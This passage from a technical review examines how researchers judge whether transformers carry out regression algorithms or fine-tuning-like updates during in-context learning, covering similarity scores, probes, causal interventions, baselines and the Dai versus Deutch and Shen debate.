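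The prediction error fell with depth, most steeply in the first few layers, and ended close to the exact solution's error. It reached that level in fewer layers for short contexts than for long ones. SimW with the exact coefficients also rose with depth for all three input distributions tested.

Yan, Li and colleagues then compared each layer with the steps of five iterative solvers: Richardson iteration, a preconditioned version of it, conjugate gradient, GD and Nesterov's accelerated GD. Richardson iteration repeatedly adds a multiple of the remaining error, y − (K + λI)c, to the coefficients c. The preconditioned version first divides each entry of that error by the sum of the corresponding row of K. For all five solvers, deeper layers generally matched later steps, and the solvers' scores were nearly the same in the late layers. They conclude that SimW scores are evidence that the model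 gradually refines its answer towards the exact solution, but cannot be used to identify which algorithm it follows.

They also proved that a transformer with 2L + 5 layers and standard softmax attention can approximate L steps of the preconditioned iteration, so their construction fits only three steps into twelve layers.

Two controls tested whether the match is specific to the right reference. The first replaced the Gaussian kernel in the reference with another standard one, the arc-cosine kernel. SimW with the arc-cosine version rose at first but declined in later layers, while SimW with the Gaussian version kept rising. So the model was not just approaching any smooth fit to the data.

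The second control changed the noise in the test labels but kept the reference's λ at the value suited to the training noise. The transformer's late layers had a larger error than the reference on cleaner labels and a smaller error on much noisier ones. Yan, Li and colleagues suggest that the network resembles an iteration that stops slightly early. Stopping early adds shrinkage, which increases error when labels are nearly clean and reduces it when they are noisy.

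### Why late layers match every solver

The similar scores in late layers follow from the geometry of the cosine. Let w* be the solution that all the solvers approach. Write the layer's implied weights as w* + e and a solver's weights as w* + s, and let e⊥ and s⊥ be the parts of e and s orthogonal to w*. For small deviations,

1 − cosine ≈ ‖e⊥ − s⊥‖²/(2‖w*‖²).

As a solver converges, s⊥ goes to zero and the right-hand side approaches ‖e⊥‖²/(2‖w*‖²), which does not depend on the solver. The score then measures only how far the layer is from the common solution. Using each solver's best-matching step also improves every solver's score.

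Subtracting the solution w* from both weight vectors before taking their cosine makes the comparison more sensitive to differences. On the running dataset, where w* = (1, 1), GD has the weights (1.5, 1) after one step and Newton's iteration has (1, 0.64) after one update. The cosine between these vectors is 0.9998, even though GD is off only in the first weight and Newton's iteration only in the second. Subtracting w* leaves (0.5, 0) and (0, −0.36), which are orthogonal, so their cosine is 0.

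### What a trained output layer can add

An output layer trained for an intermediate layer may do some of the computation itself. Suppose a layer's internal vector contains the predictions of the first and second GD steps, which use the weights (1.5, 1) and (1, 0.75) respectively. An output layer could multiply the second prediction by 4 and subtract twice the first. The result has the weights (1, 1), so it agrees exactly with OLS, although the network has run only two GD steps.

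The output layer must use the same multipliers for every context, so the gain would usually be smaller. But training it on the true labels favors any combination that lowers the error. Accelerated methods such as conjugate gradient are fast because they combine information from successive steps, so an output layer could make a slow iteration look faster than it is.

In two of their three checks on this, Yan, Li and colleagues replaced the trained network with a randomly initialised one, first keeping the output layers they had trained and then training new ones. In both cases SimW stayed near zero at every layer and the error hardly fell. This shows that output layers cannot produce the trend from random internal vectors. These checks don't rule out the kind of acceleration in the GD example, which requires a network that has already computed something useful.

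The third check, which also bears on acceleration, was to read every layer with the model's original output layer. The errors in the middle layers became less regular, but SimW still rose. Because training had fitted this output layer only to the last layer, the gradual improvement must largely come from the network itself.

Fu and colleagues' results for the LSTM support the same conclusion. They trained an output layer for each of the LSTM's ten layers, and the first layer's predictions were as good as the last layer's. Training these output layers therefore doesn't by itself make predictions appear to improve from layer to layer.

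If a network is built only from linear attention, an experimenter can compare its layers with an algorithm's steps without training output layers. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that at every layer of such a network, the number stored in the query's label position is a linear function of the query, with weights that depend on the context. The experimenter can read those weights directly and compare them with the algorithm's.

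### Probes for intermediate quantities

A regression algorithm computes other quantities on the way to its predictions. On the running dataset, OLS, ridge and GD all use the vector Xᵀy = (3, 2), and OLS turns it into the weights (1, 1). Akyürek and colleagues looked for Xᵀy and the OLS weights inside a transformer trained on 4-dimensional tasks. They used probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from a network's internal vectors while the network stays fixed. Each probe learned which positions to read, and they trained a separate probe for each number of examples.

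The probes recovered Xᵀy and the OLS weights accurately from deep layers but not from the input. Xᵀy became readable at around layer 7 and the weights at around layer 12. This order is consistent with an algorithm that first sums the products of inputs and labels and then solves for the weights. It doesn't distinguish gradient descent from a closed-form solution, because both need Xᵀy to compute the weights.

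A probe with a hidden layer did better than a linear one, so the network doesn't store the quantities in a simple linear form. But if the internal vectors contained S and Xᵀy, the more flexible probe could learn to calculate the weights itself, so its success is weaker evidence that the network calculates them. As a control, Akyürek and colleagues trained a transformer on tasks that all had the same weight vector, which made learning from the context unnecessary. Probes recovered Xᵀy much less well from this model, so the quantity isn't readable from just any trained transformer.

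Even a weight vector that a linear probe can read need not come from a regression algorithm. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, studied small transformers trained on a finite set of tasks. On familiar tasks, the internal vectors contained an average of learned vectors, one per training task, each weighted by approximately that task's probability given the context. In the earlier example with only two training vectors, (1, 1) and (1, −1), the probabilities were 0.88 and 0.12. A probe could then read the weighted average, (1, 0.76), from a model that had only compared two stored candidates.

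Conversely, a model can compute the OLS prediction without forming the weights, so a failed probe for the weights is weak evidence against OLS. For the query (0, 1), OLS predicts y2 − y1. A network could first compute the multipliers −1 and 1 from the inputs and then apply them to the labels, without representing the weight vector in any layer. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) make the same point in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?* for the one-dimensional task y = wx. After one example, a model can compute the next label as either (y1/x1)·x2 or (x2/x1)·y1, and only the first computes w.

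### Changing a quantity to see whether the model uses it

A probe can find information in a network that doesn't affect the network's output. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes ordinary probing, which looks for a correlation, from causal probing, which changes the internal vector and observes the output. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies both to transformers that predict sequences produced by interacting agents. Probes first recovered what each agent believed. The experimenters then inserted beliefs taken from a different sequence, and the model predicted the continuation of that sequence almost as well as it normally predicts the continuation of the sequence it was given.

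Kantamneni and colleagues ran such a test on regression, using 25 transformers with one to five layers that they trained on y = wx, with w between −0.75 and 0.75. Larger models usually encoded w linearly, while many small ones did not encode it at all. They then altered the internal vectors to represent w = 0.5 in every sequence and calculated the slope implied by the new prediction. The change worked in 4 models, partly worked in 5 and failed in 16. In models that encoded the square of w, slopes of both 0.5 and −0.5 appeared, as expected if the sign was lost.

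The four successes are good evidence that those models calculate w and then multiply it by the query. The failures are harder to interpret, because the model may not use w, or the altered vector may not represent w properly. The experiment also can't show how the models find w. In one dimension without noise, a single example determines w, so OLS and simple division give the same value.

An altered vector may also be unlike any that a real input produces. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), adding a chosen vector can control a model's behaviour through a part of the network that normally has the same value for every input. Copying internal vectors from a run on another real context avoids this problem, because each copied value occurs in practice.

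Such a swap could also test for an iterative algorithm. Suppose a second context has the same inputs as the running dataset but the labels −1 and −2. After two steps, GD has the weights (1, 0.75) on the first context and (−1, −0.75) on the second. If an experimenter replaces the first context's weights with the second's at this point, the next GD step still uses the first context's labels and changes the weights to (1.875, 1.125). The prediction for (0, 1) rises from −0.75 to 1.125 and approaches 1 in later steps. A network that no longer used the examples after the swap would keep predicting about −0.75.

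## How well would a different algorithm or an untrained model score?

A similarity score is hard to interpret without a baseline score from something that does not run the algorithm. Fu and colleagues' LSTM, which served as such a baseline, scored 0.920 against Newton's method, so a score of 0.9 for their transformer would not have been evidence that it runs Newton's method.

### The closest algorithm can still be far away

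When Akyürek and colleagues varied the depth of their transformers on 8-dimensional problems, the closest algorithm changed from one GD step (one layer) to ridge (two to four layers) and then to OLS (eight or more layers). They call these stages "algorithmic phases". They measured closeness by averaging the SPD over contexts with fewer examples than dimensions. The one-layer models did not match a GD step closely, even though it was the closest of the algorithms compared.

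The distances of other predictors from a GD step help us judge what counts as close. With the best step size for each number of examples, the average SPD from the GD step, divided by the dimension, is 0.21 for OLS and 0.29 for a predictor that ignores its context and always answers 0. A one-layer model at a distance of 0.15 could therefore be closer to the GD step than to any other predictor on the list, yet still be about half as far from the step as the predictor that always answers 0.

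A ranking always has a winner, even if none of the candidates fits. On the running dataset, the one-nearest-neighbour rule has these SPDs for standard normal queries:

| Candidate | SPD from the nearest-neighbour rule |
|---|---|
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 2.50 |
| OLS | 3.22 |
| One GD step, η = 1 | 4.47 |
| Always 0 | 1.93 |

Always answering 0 is closer to the rule than any of the three regression methods. Ridge is the closest of the three, so anyone who compared the rule only with them would report that it behaves most like ridge regression.

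The closest match also depends on which algorithms are left out of the comparison. Suppose a model takes exactly two GD steps with η = 1, reaching the weights (1, 0.75). Its squared distance is 0.31 from one GD step, 0.06 from OLS and 0.009 from ridge with λ = 0.5. If these were the only three algorithms compared, the model would look like ridge regression. The two-layer to four-layer transformers may have been closest to ridge for the same reason, because the only full-batch GD they were compared with took one step.

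This matters for conclusions that build on the labels. Akyürek and colleagues found a similar shift between algorithms when they varied the size of the internal vectors. They inferred that a transformer needs vectors of at least 16 numbers to come close to ridge-like solutions in 8 dimensions, and at least 32 in 16 dimensions. Their own hand-built ridge procedure needs far larger vectors, because their size grows with the square of the dimension. The comparison is fair only if the small models give nearly the same predictions as ridge. If ridge is just the closest of several poor matches, the models may be solving an easier problem.

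### A model can appear to lie between two references

Some studies place a model on a scale between two algorithms. The usual pair is ridge regression and the memorizing predictor. If the training vectors are w1, ..., wM and the label noise has variance σ², the memorizing predictor uses the weights

Σ pm·wm, where pm is proportional to exp(−Σ (yi − wmᵀxi)²/(2σ²)).

The inner sum runs over the context examples, so training vectors that fit those examples better get a larger share. In the earlier example with two training vectors, the memorizing predictor has weights (1, 0.76) on the running dataset, and ridge has (0.8, 0.6).

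Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, define a relative distance between the two. Let d be a distance between predictions, h the trained model, G the predictor that generalises to new tasks (here ridge) and M the memorizing predictor. Then

r = (d(h, G) − d(h, M)) / d(G, M), and the relative distance is (r + 1)/2.

The relative distance is 0 if the model agrees exactly with ridge and 1 if it agrees exactly with the memorizing predictor. It was measured at many points in training for transformers trained on different numbers of tasks. With few tasks, the models ended up near the memorizing predictor, and with many they stayed near ridge. With intermediate numbers of tasks, they first approached ridge and later moved towards the memorizing predictor.

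The relative distance has a serious weakness: it always lies between 0 and 1, even when the model is far from both references. This is because, by the triangle inequality, d(h, G) and d(h, M) can never differ by more than d(G, M). The following models of the running dataset illustrate this. The distances are between weight vectors, which for standard normal queries equal the root mean square differences between predictions.

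| Model's weights | Distance from ridge | Distance from memorizing predictor | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.68) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| (−0.36, 2.24) | 2.01 | 2.01 | 0.5 |
| (0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.26 | 0.0 |

The first model is halfway between the references. The second gets the same score, although its distance from each reference is eight times the distance between them. The third always answers 0 and gets the same score as a perfect ridge regression.

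For a model far from both references, r is approximately the cosine of the angle between the direction from the references to the model and the direction from ridge to the memorizing predictor. When the distance is computed from many predictions, two unrelated directions are nearly orthogonal, so r is close to 0. A model with large errors of its own would tend to have a relative distance near 0.5 and look like an even mixture of the two references.

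Two other numbers avoid this problem. The first is the position of the point closest to the model on the straight line through the two references in the space of predictions. The second is the model's distance from that point. With ridge at position 0 and the memorizing predictor at 1, the second model in the table is at 0.5 but 2.0 away from the line. The third is almost exactly on the line but at −3.9, far outside the segment between the references. Plotting the absolute distances next to the relative one, as Wurgaft and colleagues do, also reveals both problems.

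*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, by Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), contains an example of false closeness. Their two-layer transformers predicted the next state in sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. They compared each model with four predictors. Each predictor either memorises the training chains or generalises to new ones, and uses the frequencies of either single states or neighbouring pairs. When there were many training chains, models early in training resembled both single-state predictors, because both gave every state nearly the same probability, which is this task's equivalent of always answering 0.

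Besides comparing predictions, Gibson and colleagues measured how strongly the first layer attended to the preceding state, which a model needs to do if it uses pairs, and whether the second layer attended to states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current one. These measurements changed at the same points in training as the similarity to the four predictors. The researchers could still use attention to classify a model that was close to two predictors for a trivial reason.

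### Models that match neither reference

Models trained on regression can also end up between two predictors. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* reports on two-layer transformers trained on sets of 8-dimensional weight vectors, with up to 16 examples and noise of variance 0.125. Models trained on up to 128 vectors ended up approximating the memorizing predictor, and those trained on 362 or more approximated ridge. Models trained on 182 or 256 vectors ended up between the two.

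The threshold is far below the 16,000 or more vectors that Raventós and colleagues' larger transformers needed. Their smaller transformers needed about 3,000. We therefore can't tell from the number of training tasks alone which reference a model should match.

To show how the models changed during training, the 2025 paper recorded each model's 16 predictions on each of 512 sequences and projected these 8,192 numbers onto the two directions in which they varied most. In the plot, some models first curve towards ridge and then turn towards the memorizing predictor. But the two directions account for only 27.5% of the variance, so two models can be close together in the plot and still give quite different predictions. The paper therefore also reports distances computed from all the predictions.

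Another of its measurements suggests that the match with the memorizing predictor was incomplete. The local learning coefficient estimates how many parameters a network effectively uses, based on how quickly its loss rises when its parameters change slightly. A model that stores more weight vectors should need more parameters, but the estimate levelled off above 32 vectors, even though the models still seemed to approximate the memorizing predictor up to 128. According to the paper's limitations section, it is unclear whether the transformers follow either reference on all inputs.

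### Tuned constants can make a reference fit

Adjusting the reference algorithm to the model is another way to get a high score. One network that von Oswald and colleagues compared with GD++ applies the same linear-attention layer twice. Early in training, its weights agreed well with two plain GD steps, but the agreement worsened as its loss fell below GD's. Comparing it with GD++, which has one extra constant, γ, restored the agreement.

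A network with five different layers also agreed almost perfectly with GD++, but only after von Oswald and colleagues tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten constants in total. We need to know whether they found the network's algorithm or a formula flexible enough to imitate it.

On the running dataset, tuning the step sizes is enough to make two steps of gradient descent (GD) match OLS exactly. The eigenvalues of S are 2.62 and 0.38. If the first step uses η = 0.76 and the second uses η = 5.24, each step completely removes the error along one eigenvector, and the result is the OLS weights, (1, 1). Someone who tuned the step sizes on this dataset could therefore wrongly conclude that OLS and two-step GD are the same algorithm.

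The earlier variant of the dataset, with (1, 0.1) as its second input, shows the mistake. OLS still finds (1, 1), but the same two step sizes now take GD to (2.09, 0.12). The squared distance between these weights is 1.96, only slightly less than the 2 for a predictor that always answers 0. The step sizes were right for one pair of eigenvalues and had nothing to do with how OLS works.

GD++ passes this kind of test. Its ten constants stayed the same for all contexts, and it matched the network's loss even when von Oswald and colleagues changed the scale of the inputs. The network has many more numbers to set. Each example is a vector of 11 numbers, so each of the five single-head linear attention layers depends on two 11-by-11 matrices, which gives 1,210 entries in total. Because GD++ reproduces the network on new tasks with only ten constants, it captures most of what training produced.

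Comparing GD++ with an algorithm that has as many constants would still be useful. Plain GD with a separate step size for each step has only five, so some of the improvement could come from GD++'s additional five. GD with momentum, which adds a multiple of the previous change to each step, would be a fairer comparison because it also has two constants per step. The test could distinguish the two algorithms because five momentum steps from zero can use only powers of S up to the fourth, while the repeated transformations in GD++ produce much higher powers.

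The evidence from the network's parameters is weaker for five layers than for the repeated layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could average the repeated layer's trained matrices with hand-built GD++ matrices without raising the loss, but the same simple procedure failed for the five-layer network. This may only mean that the matrices need a more complicated correction before averaging, but the claim about five layers still rests mainly on the network's outputs.

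Wurgaft and colleagues tested a description with only three constants on conditions that were not used to fit it. They modelled a transformer's predictions as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors. The weight depends on the number of training tasks and the length of training, through a formula that balances how well each predictor fits the training data against how complicated it is. They fitted the formula's three constants to some combinations of task number and training length, then used them to predict others. In linear regression, the mean R² was 0.97. An earlier method fits a separate weight for each combination, so it would have needed more than 900 constants in many of their experiments and cannot predict new combinations.

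Even an R² of 0.97 needs a baseline, because the two predictors can be very similar. In the running example, ridge alone reproduces 96% of the mean square of the memorizing predictor's answers. A mixture of the two would have to score clearly higher to show that mixing matters. Wurgaft and colleagues also compared the weights predicted by their formula with the measured relative distances in regression and found a correlation of 0.99. Similarity between the predictors would not produce such a correlation by itself.

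### Language models and fine-tuning

So far the reference has been an algorithm that fits a small weight vector. A separate debate began in 2022 over whether language models learn from examples in their input as they would from fine-tuning, a short period of further training that changes the model's parameters. Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) argued in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* that they do.

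Their argument starts from a linear layer with weights W0. Training the layer by GD adds a sum of terms to its output, one for each training example:

W0·x + Σ ei·(xiᵀx),

where ei is the error signal for example i, multiplied by the step size. Linear attention to the examples in the context adds a sum of the same form. Dai and colleagues therefore describe attention as an implicit change of weights. However, the algebra works for any set of numbers in place of the error signals. It would hold equally for an untrained network, whose attention has no reason to lower the loss on the examples.

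The experiments used two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and six text classification tasks. Dai and colleagues gave each model up to 32 examples in its context. Separately, they fine-tuned it on the same examples, in the same order and with one step per example, changing only the matrices that compute the attention keys and values. They used several measures of similarity:

| Measure | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
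|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Cosine between the changes in attention output (SimAOU) | 0.186 | 0.225 |
| The same with random changes | 0.002 | −0.001 |
| Cosine between attention scores (SimAM), before fine-tuning | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 0.442 | 0.434 |

The first row gives the share of test examples that the model got right with examples in its context, among those it got wrong without help and right after fine-tuning. In-context learning had an average accuracy of about 76% over all test examples for both models, so even an unrelated method with the same accuracy might have made many of these corrections.

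The share also leaves out cases in which only in-context learning succeeds, so these cases don't lower it. On one sentiment task with 872 test sentences, the smaller model was right on 92.7% with examples in its context and on 73.9% after fine-tuning. In-context learning must therefore have been right on at least 164 sentences that the fine-tuned model got wrong.

SimAOU compares how the two procedures change the output of each attention layer. A cosine of 0.186 is well above the value of about 0.02 that is typical for two random vectors in 2,000 dimensions, but that is an easy baseline, since almost any shared influence would produce a higher cosine. At 0.186, even the best rescaling of one change to match the other leaves more than 96% of the other's squared length unexplained.

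SimAM, which compares the attention scores within the test sentence, has a better baseline because Dai and colleagues also report its value before fine-tuning. That value was already about three quarters of the final score, so only the rise of roughly 0.1 can be evidence that the two kinds of learning are similar.

### What an untrained network scores

A random change shows what score to expect when two procedures have nothing in common, but not when they use the same examples and the same network without sharing a learning algorithm. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, therefore repeated the comparison with two networks that had not learned to use examples in their context. One had entirely random parameters. The other kept only the trained embeddings, which turn words into vectors and back, and normalisation settings.

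They also corrected both measures. Dai and colleagues had rescaled the attention outputs to the same length before subtracting, which can make unrelated changes look similar. Suppose the original output is a vector z of length 1, and the two procedures add random vectors r and r′, each with a squared length of 3. All three vectors are orthogonal. The new outputs, z + r and z + r′, have length 2. After rescaling to length 1, the changes are (r − z)/2 and (r′ − z)/2. Both contain −z/2, so their cosine is 1/4 instead of 0. Without the rescaling, the average SimAOU of the trained 1.3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.187 to 0.102.

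For attention scores, Deutch and colleagues compared the changes from the original scores instead of the scores themselves, so that whatever was there before would no longer count. The averages over the five tasks for which they report untrained networks are:

| Network | Changes in attention output | Changes in attention scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Trained embeddings and normalisation only | 0.12 | 0.10 |
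| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

For attention outputs, at least one of the untrained networks matched or beat the trained one on four of the five tasks, so this measure does not detect an ability acquired in training. The result for attention scores is less clear, because the trained model scored higher than the fully untrained one on three tasks and on average. Deutch and colleagues describe the untrained models' similarity scores as "at least as good", which fits the results for attention outputs better than those for attention scores.

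In Yan, Li and colleagues' comparison with kernel regression, untrained random networks scored near zero. Such a result is much better evidence that training produced the match than one where the untrained control also scores well.

### The order in which layers receive information

Deutch and colleagues also point out a structural difference between the two procedures. When a model reads examples in its context, each layer can use only the results of earlier layers. Fine-tuning calculates the error at the end of the network and passes it back through all the later layers to the one it changes, which a single pass through the network cannot do directly.

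They designed a version of GD without this problem. It treats each layer in turn as if it were the last, uses the model's output layer to turn that layer's output into a prediction, and updates only the layer being treated as last to reduce the error. Averaged over six tasks, the cosine between changes in attention output rose from 0.102 to 0.167, and the cosine between changes in attention scores rose from 0.267 to 0.336. Dai and colleagues' original SimAM fell from 0.435 to 0.283.

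It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the order of the layers. The layer-by-layer version made much larger changes to the parameters, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that this raised the scores. They also compared the untrained networks only with ordinary GD, so we don't know how well an untrained network would agree with the layer-by-layer version.

The changes produced by the two versions of GD also had a cosine of only about 0.1 to 0.2 with each other. Two largely unrelated methods can therefore score similarly against in-context learning, because many different changes can have the same low cosine with the one it produces.

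### The order of the examples

Shen and colleagues tested whether in-context learning and GD are equally sensitive to the order of the examples, as they must be if they are equivalent. Full-batch GD ignores order. Using LLaMa-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, they put eight examples from a news classification task in ten orders and measured how much the output probabilities varied. In-context learning was more sensitive to the order than GD.

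This rules out full-batch GD as an exact description, but Deutch and colleagues note that the objection doesn't apply to methods that use one example at a time, as Dai and colleagues' did. Shen and colleagues also tested stochastic gradient descent and Adam, which can depend on the order of the examples, and found that in-context learning was still significantly more sensitive to order than either. Since sensitivity varies with the step size and the number of passes over the data, this is evidence against the versions they ran rather than against every sequential method.

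Another argument is that the real parameters don't fit von Oswald and colleagues' construction, which would require more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the matrices to be zero in a model of LLaMa's size. The real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. This is weak evidence because the number of zeros depends on the coordinates. Rotating a network's internal vectors, and its matrices to match, can fill a sparse matrix with non-zero entries without changing any linear attention output.

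Their broadest comparison covered four text classification tasks, with one to eight examples. They fine-tuned either the whole model or a single value matrix in one layer, for 200 passes over the examples. Besides accuracy, they measured how many of the model's ten most probable next tokens (words or parts of words) were the same under fine-tuning and in-context learning, and how similar the probabilities of the shared tokens were. For comparison, they computed the same scores between two in-context runs with the examples in different orders.

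Comparing two in-context runs with the examples in different orders gives a more useful baseline than a random one, because it shows how much agreement to expect when the procedure stays the same. Two such runs agreed with each other consistently better than either form of fine-tuning agreed with in-context learning, so the gap between fine-tuning and in-context learning was larger than the effect of reordering the examples.

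Shen and colleagues' additional experiment also provides a baseline for fine-tuning by comparing fine-tuned versions of the same model that differed in step size and number of passes. Apart from versions saved very early, most pairs had little overlap in their most probable tokens. Two runs of gradient descent can differ from each other about as much as fine-tuning differs from in-context learning, so low overlap with one fine-tuned model is weak evidence against gradient descent in general.

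The fine-tuned models also did poorly on the tasks. Their accuracy on news classification was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512. Shen and colleagues attribute the low figure to overfitting, and they see the different numbers of examples that fine-tuning and in-context learning need as a further sign that the two procedures differ. Dai and colleagues had made only one pass over up to 32 examples, using the step size that gave the best validation accuracy, and their fine-tuned models reached about 65% on the same task. The two studies disagree partly because they compared in-context learning with different versions of gradient descent.
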